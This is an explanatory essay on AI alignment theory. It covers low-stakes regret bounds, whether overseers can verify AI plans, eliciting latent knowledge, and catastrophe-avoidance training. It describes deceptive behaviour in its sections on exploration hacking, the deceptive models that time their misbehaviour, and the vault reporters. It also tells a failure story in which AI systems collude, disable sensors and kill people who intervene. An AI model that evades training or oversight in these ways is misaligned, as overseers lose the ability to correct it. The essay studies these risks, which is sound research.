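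Shah agreed that the low-stakes version was better, though for a different reason. It requires the reward function to be good enough only on the examples the AI actually trains on, whereas his alternative assumption requires it to be right everywhere. He added that the low-stakes setting rules out tampering with the reward almost as completely as his assumption does. Christiano thought the low-stakes setting was the more honest way to rule it out, because it describes a world that might exist. If the developers' own training method creates high stakes in that world, they have failed to solve the problem. He conceded that this safeguard is imperfect, since U itself depends on how developers train the AI.

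Another commenter pointed out that the bound leaves out the difficulty of overseeing the AI in unfamiliar situations. In the low-stakes setting, the AI never has to generalize far, because it continues to be trained as its situation changes. But someone still has to score its decisions correctly in each new situation, so the overseer has to generalize that far instead.

### When the objective is only roughly right

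The derivation also assumes that developers can calculate U exactly. They can't, because the best delivery plan may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano therefore lowers the goal to an AI that is expected to do as well as an aligned one, given what is known at the time, even if it turns out to do worse.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a version of the bound for an imperfect objective. Their paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use inside an AI company. If the trained AI still makes mistakes in a fraction ε of cases, the bound becomes

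O(ρk√T + ρεT).

If ε is 1% in the earlier example, with ρ = 1, k = 10 and a million decisions, each of the two terms is 10,000, so the bound is 2% of what is at stake. After 100 million decisions, the share from slow learning falls to 0.1%, but the share from wrong scores is still 1%, and more training on the same objective would never remove it. When stakes are low, the problem of unfamiliar situations therefore fades with time, leaving the quality of the objective as the remaining problem.

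The second term also assumes that each mistake does at most ρ harm, however the mistakes are related. An AI trying to do harm could choose mistakes whose effects combine. Buhl and colleagues plan for this by assuming that every remaining error is as damaging as possible and asking how many errors the agent would need to sabotage a piece of research. In their design, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a paper. Developers then reset the data centre so that errors cannot build up from one run to the next. The scheme could still miss true but slightly misleading statements that accumulate over many papers.

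### Is this half of the problem nearly solved?

One reader later reread Christiano's essay and concluded that researchers could "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment, and so regard outer alignment as mostly solved. The reader thought current techniques were good enough, though not formally proven. In support, the reader said that stories about AI disasters increasingly relied on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly.

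That last observation is weak evidence, because people may now worry less about gradual failures for reasons unrelated to whether anyone can prevent them.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, gave Transformer two better arguments for optimism. He argued that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no new model will gain a decisive advantage. He also argued that models trained on human writing already understand human values fairly well. If the first argument is right, the world is closer to the low-stakes setting than many people feared. That makes the premise of Christiano's argument more plausible, but it doesn't provide the good objective the argument requires. The second argument is relevant to the objective, because a model that understands what people want can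 help score other models' decisions, though it may also understand what people will fail to notice.

Buhl and colleagues test this more directly, because their plan depends on low stakes and they examined what else it would need. They judged the overall argument "not strong with current techniques" and expected good human judgements to be among the hardest parts to secure. Random errors by judges should average out during training, but systematic errors would not, and they belong to the term in the bound that never shrinks.

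They also had no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. Christiano's definitions assume that the AI sometimes acts at random, which lets developers compare what it does with what it could have done. A model that steers its own exploration can prevent the comparisons needed to correct it.

The reader's claim is reasonable for mistakes that people can recognise, since developers can keep finding and penalising them. It has much less support for decisions that overseers can't evaluate, and the low-stakes assumption doesn't make those decisions easier to score.

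### Small steps that nobody understands

Christiano does not think low stakes make AI safe. In the essay he imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand the pieces. Suppose the warehouse AI makes 1,000 changes to its software, and each destroys a thousandth of the remaining value of the business without anyone noticing. Together the changes destroy about 63% of the value, even though any one of them would be trivial to reverse.

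His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) follows such a process across a whole economy. AI systems start running factories, warehouses and investment funds, and for a while people understand what the systems are doing. Then the work becomes too complicated to evaluate directly, so people judge it by its results. In some early failures, a financial adviser AI puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In another, drones in a war game let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it.

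People fix each of these problems sensibly. They penalise the AI when fraud comes to light, even much later, and they audit the auditors. If someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others can see it. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that might ever look bad. People get better homes and products, and they become healthier and happier by every measure they have.

But AI systems are also creating the new sensors, the communications and the regulations. In his 2023 talk, Christiano gave a further reason to expect people to lose track. People who deploy AI in a new field now usually have to understand that field quite well, but AI could take over the job of deployment too.

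By this stage in the story, warnings are no longer useful. Some AI auditors report that everything is fine. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. For a while, people could still shut down the new factories while experts investigated, but a country that did so alone would fall hopelessly behind its military rivals. Eventually the machines disable the sensors, fill the training data with permanent good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

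The story ends suddenly, and its final step is not low-stakes by Christiano's definition. It describes how a world can stop being low-stakes without anyone choosing that. People could reverse the early decisions because they controlled the sensors and the retraining. As AI systems took over both, a single bad decision could do more harm, though no single step appeared to cause the change.

Continual training also works as intended almost to the end. The objective has become to ensure that no trouble is ever reported, and the AI systems have almost no regret on that objective. A regret bound limits losses only on the objective that developers train on.

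Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. He thought that in it alignment was harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he put each at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile. He also thought it somewhat improbable that every AI would end up pursuing a natural extension of its training objective, but he chose that version to isolate the problem of outer alignment.

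A commenter asked why an inspector AI would not expose the plot for the large reward it could earn. Christiano answered that it would if it could explain the danger in terms people could follow, because people would train some systems to do that. The failure therefore requires plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after AI helpers have pointed out every problem. He expected events to become that hard to follow eventually, but thought AI systems would more likely have had time to help solve alignment first.

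## Arguments about whether an overseer can foresee what the AI foresees

When stakes are low, people have time to correct an AI, but overseers still have to notice that a plan needs correcting. Whether they can notice depends on how hard plans are to check, whether AI helpers can keep up with the AI they check, and whether developers can train those helpers to report what they know.

### Is checking easier than proposing?

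The best-known argument that people cannot check an advanced AI's plans comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect such an AI to kill everyone. He argues that an AI smarter than people in some domain will consider options they would never think of. Its outputs will also affect a world that nobody fully understands, so people can't tell from reading a plan whether the results will be good. He compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know.

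Yudkowsky adds that the most useful plans will be the hardest to check. If people can work out all the effects of a plan in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. He applies this to "pivotal acts", actions drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and concludes that people could not check any plan powerful enough to achieve one.

Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He writes that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He also doubts that safety depends on a single enormous act. AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as alignment research or convincing demonstrations of risk, and an overseer might be able to check each one.

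Everyday experience supports him. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and auditors often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Similarly, finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check.

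Critics reply that NP is a biased sample, because it includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Their counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes running. This is easy, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

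The counterexample is correct, but an overseer rarely has to accept arbitrary programs. Someone who wants a program that halts can ask for one that obviously halts and reject any that are too convoluted to follow. Similarly, someone who orders a six-inch-high pile of sand doesn't need a precise ruler if they can ask for a higher pile.

Sending plans back protects overseers only from plans they know they don't understand. A plan can also look simple and contain a flaw they miss, and an AI that wanted approval for a bad plan would search for such a plan. Defenders answer that overseers don't have to find the flaw unaided. It is hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a particular hole once somebody points it out. One defender looked at results from a contest for innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and thought even laypeople could quickly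 recognise the tricks once someone explained them.

That is encouraging, but the contestants were human and somebody had already found the tricks. Confirming ten real flaws also doesn't rule out an eleventh. Experiments are needed to find out how much AI critics and debates help human judges in practice.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says he thinks everyday experience suggests the opposite. He expects that if he picked a random item in his house, such as a keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that don't influence buyers. A badly placed screen, for instance, makes its owner hold their neck at an awkward angle, but they notice only that their neck hurts later. Wentworth expects alignment work that people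 delegate to AI to have similar hidden flaws.

One commenter objected that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that checking is easy, when the claim at issue was that checking is easier than producing. For example, people can tell that a bottle holds water without knowing how to make a bottle. By this argument, a refrigerator's hidden faults would count against Christiano only if finding them were harder than designing a better refrigerator from scratch. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano doesn't think checking is easy in general, and considers it hard to judge whether a job candidate is good.

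Wentworth answered that a single property can be enough to block delegation. If people's survival depends on an AI having some property that nobody can check for, being able to check everything else doesn't help. His candidates include whether the AI is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its concept of "human" extends to new cases as ours does.

Checking an AI's proposal can be easier than producing it and still be too much work for an overseer. Suppose that designing the warehouse's new tracking system takes 1,000 hours of skilled work, and checking the design thoroughly takes 100. Checking is ten times easier, as Christiano would expect, but an overseer with only ten hours will still miss things, possibly including the property that Wentworth worries about. Christiano's claim is therefore most useful if AI helpers can do most of the checking and the overseer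 can rely on their reports.

### A certified proof and an unchecked plan

In mathematics, people can now check work that none of them could read in full. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

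Reading the proof without a break at one line per second would take more than six months. Nobody has to read it, because a program can check that every step obeys the rules, and the theorem follows if they all do. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program works, but the statement and the program are tiny compared with the proof. The motives of the AI that wrote the proof hardly matter, because a deceptive AI couldn't get an invalid step accepted unless it found a bug in the checker.

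No checker like this exists for the plan to replace the warehouse's tracking system. To build one, developers would need to state formally what they want, for example that parcels reach customers sooner, the records stay accurate and staff can still undo the change. They would also need a model of the drivers, customers and software accurate enough to prove that the plan has those effects. Yudkowsky's argument is about outputs like this plan, whose consequences depend on a world that people have only partly described.

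Wentworth gives a smaller example, in which a contractor sends him a large piece of code and he wants to know whether it does what he asked and has no security holes. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, could answer this in principle. But he thinks writing the specification would be at least as much work as writing the code. The Riemann proof suggests that AI can now supply very long proofs, which would leave the specification as the main difficulty. Wentworth doesn't think he could write some specifications at all. For example, he wouldn't know how to specify "the best refrigerator for me", because he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough.

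Many tasks are easy to check in some respects and hard to check in others. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly check whether it works. A few minutes of clicking can show that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

Waiting for results doesn't always help. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers building an expensive product that works only if each does their part correctly. When it fails, the worker who made one small connector still doesn't know whether they did their job properly, and finding out would be a large project. Rewarding that worker based on the outcome would therefore be little better than guessing.

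### A planner and a supervisor that share one model

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as it could. He is most optimistic about a reward that gets smarter alongside the AI being trained. He described a simple version of this in a December 2022 written exchange with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture.

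The design has one neural network with two outputs, a planner that proposes actions and a supervisor that answers questions about what those actions would do. A person uses the supervisor's answers to judge each plan, and that judgement is the planner's reward. The person scores the supervisor by questioning it about its answers and comparing them with other possible answers.

Both outputs learn from the same data. If the planner wants to use a calculator or run an experiment, the person and the supervisor first judge whether that seems like a good idea. Afterwards, the planner and supervisor both see the result. Christiano usually imagines giving the planner foresight rewards.

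Christiano requires only that the supervisor's answers be at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs. If someone asks what will happen to the temperature of a room when they turn on a machine, the supervisor might answer that there is a 30% chance it falls and a 70% chance it stays the same. That answer is good enough if the planner's implicit beliefs are no more accurate.

Suppose the warehouse planner in effect assigns a 95% probability to the clock stopping at the depot, and chose the new tracking system for that reason. An overseer that assigns this a 5% probability fails the requirement, because the planner's network contains better information than the overseer receives.

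Christiano thought this was achievable because the planner's beliefs are somewhere inside the network that the supervisor also uses, so gradient descent can always produce a supervisor that reports them. It will produce a different supervisor only if that one gets a better score.

Alfour tested the idea with a story in which oversight fails:

1. The supervisor and the people it helps are good at judging what a plan will do over the next day.
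2. The planner learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within a day, or even a week.
3. The planner gains a new ability and can now plan years ahead.
4. It recommends a plan whose harm appears only after years.
5. The supervisor and the people see nothing wrong and approve the plan.

Christiano objected that the third step doesn't explain how the planner gained the new ability. The planner hasn't carried out any plans that last for years either. It might have learned to reason more deductively, or learned a procedure that works over a few steps and also happens to work over many. Whatever the explanation, he asked why the supervisor would not improve in the same way, since it shares the planner's network and data.

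Alfour suggested that the planner might learn by interacting with the world. For example, it could search the internet for teaching techniques and try ten of them, of which only the last works. Christiano answered that the supervisor would see the same ten attempts and could use what it learned from them to understand the planner's proposals.

This is a good answer to the worry that the supervisor will lack the ability, but it is less convincing on whether training will make the supervisor use that ability to answer questions. Over three years, developers can check more than a thousand successive one-day forecasts against what happened, but only those three-year forecasts made at the very beginning. The supervisor's score on nearly all long-range questions therefore depends on which answers people find convincing. A supervisor that has learned to give convincing answers would score well on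 those questions even if the planner's own forecasts were more accurate.

Christiano did not claim to have solved this. He told Alfour that his research focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands something about a plan's consequences but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding in its answers.

*AGI Ruin* also objects to using one AI to check another. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants to make staples, and a second AI that checks the designs and secretly wants to make paper clips. If both are clever enough, the designer can promise the checker a share of the universe for letting a design through. Christiano's planner and supervisor share one network, so if that network is deceptively aligned, they may not need to bargain. Christiano requires the answers to be honest, but it is hard to see how scoring them on how convincing they are could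 enforce this on a model that was trying to pass.

During the conversation, Alfour's worry shifted to the possibility that the important reasoning might move out of the network altogether, into its notes, its tools and other systems. The planner might also build a successor and misjudge whether it was safe. The supervisor could then report all the planner's beliefs and still give no warning.

Christiano thought this mostly deferred the problem. If an AI is hard to align because it will build another AI that is hard to align, someone still has to explain what makes the second one hard. Overseers would also judge the planner's decisions, including any decision to build a successor, partly by their effects on alignment. But he accepted that even a model with only pencil and paper could carry out kinds of reasoning that don't happen inside the network. Such a system could deliberately disempower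 everyone without any internal representation of that fact.

The two men agreed this was probably their main disagreement but ran out of time before resolving it. If Alfour is right, matching the planner's beliefs is too low a standard, because no part of the network represents what the whole system will do. But meeting even that standard requires a way to get a model to report the information it contains.

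### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues study that problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's many sensors and moving parts. As in their camera example, a predictor forecasts the footage, and a search procedure picks a sequence of actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake while the forecast video still looked perfect. The predictor has latent knowledge of the fake, because it had to take the fake into account to forecast the video. If people could ask it whether the diamond was still there, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

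Developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answers, and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder cases. But at least two quite different reporters would do well in this training.

- The *direct translator* works out what the predictor believes and expresses it in human terms. The predictor may keep track of what is at every point in space, for example, and the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the room" or "in the thief's bag".
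- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

The two reporters give the same answers in easy cases, where people believe the truth. When a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. With a human simulator, the vault's AI would still have a reason to fool the camera.

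The problem covers only plain questions with clear answers. Christiano and colleagues mainly want the reporter to show whether things look normal for the normal reason, and they don't expect it to teach people new physics. For the warehouse, the question would be whether the average delivery time fell because vans arrive sooner or because the clock stops sooner.

Even a perfect reporter of this kind would miss some dangers. For example, someone might watch an advertisement designed by a brilliant manipulator and come to share the manipulator's goals five years later without ever noticing anything wrong. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with subtle manipulation in other ways.

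### Twenty wrong labels in a thousand

Human mistakes give the human simulator an advantage in training. Suppose developers ask 1,000 questions of the form "Has this parcel reached the customer?", and people label the answers from the drivers' photographs. In 20 cases, the driver left the parcel at a neighbour's house with a similar door, and the labellers wrongly answered yes.

A truthful reporter that knows where every parcel is will answer no in those 20 cases, so its measured error is 2%. A reporter that imitates the labellers will answer yes, and its measured error is zero. If nothing else separates the two, training favours the imitator.

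The result depends on the mistakes being predictable. If the labellers had instead pressed the wrong button at random 20 times, the imitator could not have predicted which labels would be wrong. Its best guess would have been the correct answer each time, so its answers would also have differed from 20 of the labels.

| The 1,000 labels | Labels the truthful reporter gets "wrong" | Labels the imitator gets "wrong" |
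|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0 |
| 20 predictable mistakes | 20 | 0 |
| 20 random mistakes | 20 | 20 |
| 20 predictable mistakes, which developers find and remove | 0 | 0 |

Yudkowsky thinks human raters will unavoidably make predictable mistakes. According to *AGI Ruin*, these mistakes are regular and simple enough for an AI to learn, so the best explanation of people's answers includes them.

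An imitator that is wrong about only 2% of plans can still be wrong about every plan that is carried out, because the planner picks the plans with the highest ratings. Suppose the planner considers 1,000 plans and the imitator is wrong about 20 of them, which it rates as excellent. If it rates none of the others as highly, the planner will choose one of those 20 every time.

Christiano and colleagues treat labelling mistakes as a serious problem but probably not the fundamental one. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better, so that the reporter isn't penalised over matters of taste or doubt. They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. This can often leave people unsure, as long as enough questions remain on which they are almost never mistaken. Christiano and colleagues give an error rate of one in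 a billion as an example, and did not find it extraordinary for people with such help. That rate seems plausible for questions about a diamond in plain view, but much less so for questions about the effects of a new tracking system over several years.

They also suggest training the reporter on fewer examples, because more data of the same quality could make the outcome worse. Suppose training has a built-in preference for the truthful reporter, strong enough to outweigh 30 labeling mistakes. With 1,000 labels and an error rate of 2%, there are 20 mistakes, so training produces the truthful reporter. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, there are 2,000 mistakes, so training produces the imitator.

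Even perfect labels would only make the two reporters fit the data equally well, as the table shows, so Christiano and colleagues concentrate on which one training would produce in that case. They think it plausible that training would find the direct translator, since the predictor already models what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer, but they don't want to depend on this.

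### Attempts to separate the two reporters

One way to break the tie is to include cases where people who watch the video are fooled but the developers know the truth. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to do this and, for each, looked for any conceivable situation where it would fail.

They began with a human operator who runs the vault and tries to fool other people. Suppose the camera system has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while the observers think only of 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. The operator then labels the case correctly, but a reporter that imitates the observers gets it wrong.

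But training could then produce a better imitator, one that answers as a person would after checking all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

AI helpers might close the gap by doing research and explaining the results to people. Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that such helpers were honest and did their best. Even then, explaining something could take far more computing power than learning to predict it. For example, training an AI to predict how proteins fold might take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The vault's AI could then predict things that the helpers never manage to explain to people.

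The last idea was to search directly for the understanding of the world that gives people the best predictions, and have them adopt it. But that understanding may not use concepts like "diamond" or "thief" at all. People could then predict the video perfectly and still not know how to label the answer to their own question. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones *ontology identification*.

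These worst cases show that no version of the training data considered so far guarantees a truthful reporter, but they provide little evidence about which reporter a real training run would produce. The authors chose this worst-case standard because they feared that a method that worked on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a group of contest entries that tried to detect a human simulator from its internal activity, since it has to contain a model of human beliefs. Developers could train another model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and suspect that the reporter was a human simulator if that activity helped a lot. One difficulty is that a truthful reporter's activity would help too, because people are right about most things, so knowing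 the truth makes it easier to predict what they think.

### An impossibility result from 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that a year of work would bring significant progress towards either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contributes to that understanding by stating the problem mathematically and proving two theorems about when training can go wrong.

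They represent the world as a network of variables in which arrows show what causes what. Some variables are *observable* to the developers and others are *latent*, or hidden from them. In their simplest example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the reward for an answer about sunshine can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

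Better instruments can make a latent variable observable. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. But access to the same data isn't always enough. In another example, a person receives everything that a drone's laser scanner records but can't make sense of the points, while the drone's AI uses them to judge the shapes and distances of objects. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on giving the overseer the same data as the AI.

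Friedl and colleagues distinguish a *truthful* answer, which is correct, from an *honest* one, which reports the AI's own best guess. If the question is about a variable Y, the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y given what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ given what the AI observes)

for every other possible answer y′. Here P is the probability according to the AI's own model of the world. The two kinds of answer can come apart when the AI is mistaken. In suitable environments, Friedl and colleagues prove, a capable enough AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Correct feedback would then reward honesty.

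But feedback comes from an evaluator, which can only reward answers that match its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that always gives the evaluator's best guess an *evaluation simulator*. It is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator doesn't have to be human.

An AI is "robustly capable" if it does as well as possible under its training objective, however the environment changes. Their first theorem is that if evaluators make mistakes in training that an AI could learn to predict, like the mistakes about the similar doors, then every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. In the warehouse example, the truthful reporter can't be robustly capable, because it loses points on the 20 mistaken labels.

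The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, so honest AIs and evaluation simulators get identical scores in training. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable AIs, it may produce an evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct. Every label in training is right, but the AI may have learned to predict what the engineer would think, in which case it will approve code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to see.

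The first theorem's strong conclusion depends on the assumption that the AI does as well as possible in every situation. No real AI does, and Christiano himself was wary of arguments that assume optimal behaviour. A real model might never learn to predict a rare human mistake. But as models become more capable, fewer mistakes will be too rare or subtle for them to learn to predict, so developers should increasingly expect the behaviour the theorem describes.

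The second theorem is less discouraging than the paper's title. It shows that an evaluation simulator is possible but doesn't estimate how likely one is. It also assumes that training doesn't favor some solutions over others, whereas gradient descent finds some more easily. Developers might be able to exploit this by making honest reporting easier to learn. The 2021 report considered several such methods and found a counterexample to each, though these counterexamples were again worst cases.

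Friedl and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the difficulty of ontology identification. They say their results also apply to the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, which is designed to answer questions honestly and not to act. An AI with no goals in the world can still learn to give the answers its evaluator expects.

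Their result does not cover training methods that use more than an AI's behaviour. If developers could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, they could reward answers that match those beliefs, even on questions that no evaluator could answer. Friedl and colleagues list this among the directions they would most like others to try, but caution that a model may not have beliefs that anyone can interpret. Work in this area includes "activation oracles", a 2025 approach that trains language models to explain internal activity.

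Rewarding a model based on what a belief-reader finds can also teach the model to fool the belief-reader. Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Alfour raised the same concern in 2022. Christiano also did not find this kind of training especially appealing, but he pointed out that developers can find out how badly it fails without waiting for a dangerous AI. They can train a present-day model to avoid thinking about something, then check whether it has learned to think about it in a form their tools don't recognise.

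## The theory of recognising catastrophic actions and never taking them

Suppose the warehouse AI proposes new access rules for its computers. The rules would speed up deliveries but leave the AI as the only one able to edit the records or switch the system off. If overseers approved the plan once, they would permanently lose control.

Protecting people from plans like this requires two separate things. Somebody must recognise that the plan is catastrophic, and the AI must never carry out such plans, even in situations that didn't come up in training.

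Recognising catastrophic actions is part of outer alignment, or evaluation, which requires an objective that ranks behaviour as people want. An objective that gave a high score to a clever plan for disempowering people would fail this requirement. Even if every score in training is correct, the model could still do something terrible in a situation nobody scored, so making sure it never takes a catastrophic action is part of inner alignment, or robustness.

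Both jobs have to be done well. If overseers can't tell that the access rules are dangerous, even an AI that follows their judgement extremely reliably will propose them. And an AI that ignores their judgement once in a billion decisions may still take control, even if the overseers can recognise the danger.

### Why a good average is not enough

The obvious method is to give catastrophic actions a very low score and train as usual. Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this, but he explains in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* why it may not be enough. Training this way ensures good behaviour only on average, and only in situations that resemble those in training. The model may also have learned to pursue something other than the score.

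Suppose a model takes a catastrophic action at random once in every billion decisions. Over a billion decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If training is much shorter than that, it will probably never reveal the failure, as in Christiano's one-in-a-quadrillion example. Making the penalty larger hardly helps, because a penalty can't change the model if it is never applied. Even if an ordinary decision scores 1 and a catastrophe scores minus a million, the failure lowers the model's true average score by only about 0.001.

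Hubinger also calculated how much reassurance a clean training record provides. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in all m training decisions and now faces n decisions in deployment, with the same chance of failure each time. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is n/(m + n + 1). That is about 50% when deployment involves as many decisions as training. Reducing it to 1% requires about 99 times as many decisions in training as in deployment, which is unrealistic for a widely used system. The odds improve considerably if it would take several failures to do irreparable harm.

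A deceptive model that can't tell training from deployment might misbehave at random, at a rate it chooses, and hope to do so only after training ends. If the two periods are equally long, its best rate gives it a 50% chance of getting through training undetected and, if it does, a 50% chance of misbehaving in deployment.

Some researchers hope to shape a model's goals only roughly, for example by giving it a low tolerance for risk, since catastrophic actions tend to be risky. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes one such proposal and objects that nothing formally connects the training objective to the goal a model learns. Without that connection, developers can't guarantee even a rough preference.

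### The catastrophe oracle and the hardening loop

In 2016 Christiano proposed a theory, which he called learning with catastrophes, of how an AI could avoid catastrophes altogether. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

The agent works in episodes, such as single days at the warehouse. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a *transcript*, a record of everything the agent observed and did. During training, developers can show any transcript to a *catastrophe oracle*, which judges whether it is catastrophic. The oracle might be a quality analyst. Developers can also make up transcripts, so they can start training before the agent has done anything in the real world.

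The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if it meets two conditions:

- The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
- The agent's observations were plausible enough that people could reasonably expect it to handle them.

The agent cannot consult the oracle while it is working, because an analyst would not have time to review each action. The method fails if a real episode ever produces a catastrophic transcript, so developers have to teach the agent the oracle's judgement beforehand. Christiano assumes that at least one policy never leads to a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does, and he wants the agent to earn about as much reward as the best such policy.

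If developers could consult the oracle without limit, they could "harden" the agent before every real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any run produces a catastrophic transcript, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again.
3. Once no environment produces one, let the agent begin the real episode.

For a competent learner, the loop eventually ends. The number of transcripts developers have to add is at most the number of examples needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

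The difficulty is the search in the first step, which grows exponentially. If a warehouse day consisted of only 100 yes-or-no sensor readings, there would be about 10³⁰ possible days. Checking them all at a billion simulated days per second would take roughly 40 trillion years.

Christiano's practical substitute is a game between the agent and an adversary, a second AI that plays the part of the environment. If the transcript is catastrophic, the adversary wins, and developers add the transcript to both AIs' training data, with a reward of −1 for the agent and +1 for the adversary, before starting again. Once the adversary has lost a fixed number of games in a row, the real episode begins. Developers then have to hope that if the adversary could not cause a catastrophic transcript, the real environment won't either.

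### What the oracle has to foresee

A human oracle might be good enough for a weak AI, but a powerful AI could take catastrophic actions that look harmless, as the new access rules might look to a busy analyst. Hardening would not help, because it only removes failures that the oracle recognises. Christiano therefore wants the oracle to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the AI in training and can find out what that AI knows about its own actions. Finding this out again requires a way to elicit latent knowledge.

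Shah pointed out that the theory also depends on how the oracle assigns blame. Suppose the oracle judges only outcomes, and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate. Then for any outcome the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it no matter what the agent does. For example, a simulated meteorite could destroy the warehouse and everyone in it. No policy would be safe in every environment, so the hardening loop could never finish.

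One solution is to limit what the environment can do. The other is to have the oracle judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome, which in practice means asking whether the harm caused by the agent's actions was foreseeable. Another commenter noted that Christiano's two conditions already require a bad decision. Shah replied that the theory then covers only foreseeable catastrophes, and that Christiano should have said so openly.

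The commenter also gave a practical reason for this narrower aim. An agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would neglect its actual task, because it would spend much of its effort looking for dangers and building up the means to prevent them. But Christiano didn't explain how the oracle should decide which catastrophes an agent is responsible for.

That decision requires a prediction, because to judge the access rules the oracle has to determine whether losing control was foreseeable at the time. The answer depends on whose foresight counts. If the standard is what the analyst could have foreseen, an AI that understands the computers better than the analyst will escape blame for the most dangerous plans. The oracle could instead use what the AI could have foreseen, but then it needs access to what the AI knew. A catastrophe oracle for powerful AI therefore faces the same difficulty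 as any other overseer, though its question is narrower. It only has to recognise when a plan would do irreversible harm, not rank two reasonable delivery plans.

Christiano hopes to make this easier by leaving a very wide margin around catastrophe. The AI could refuse any plan that came close to being irreversible, including many harmless plans, as long as it could still do useful work.

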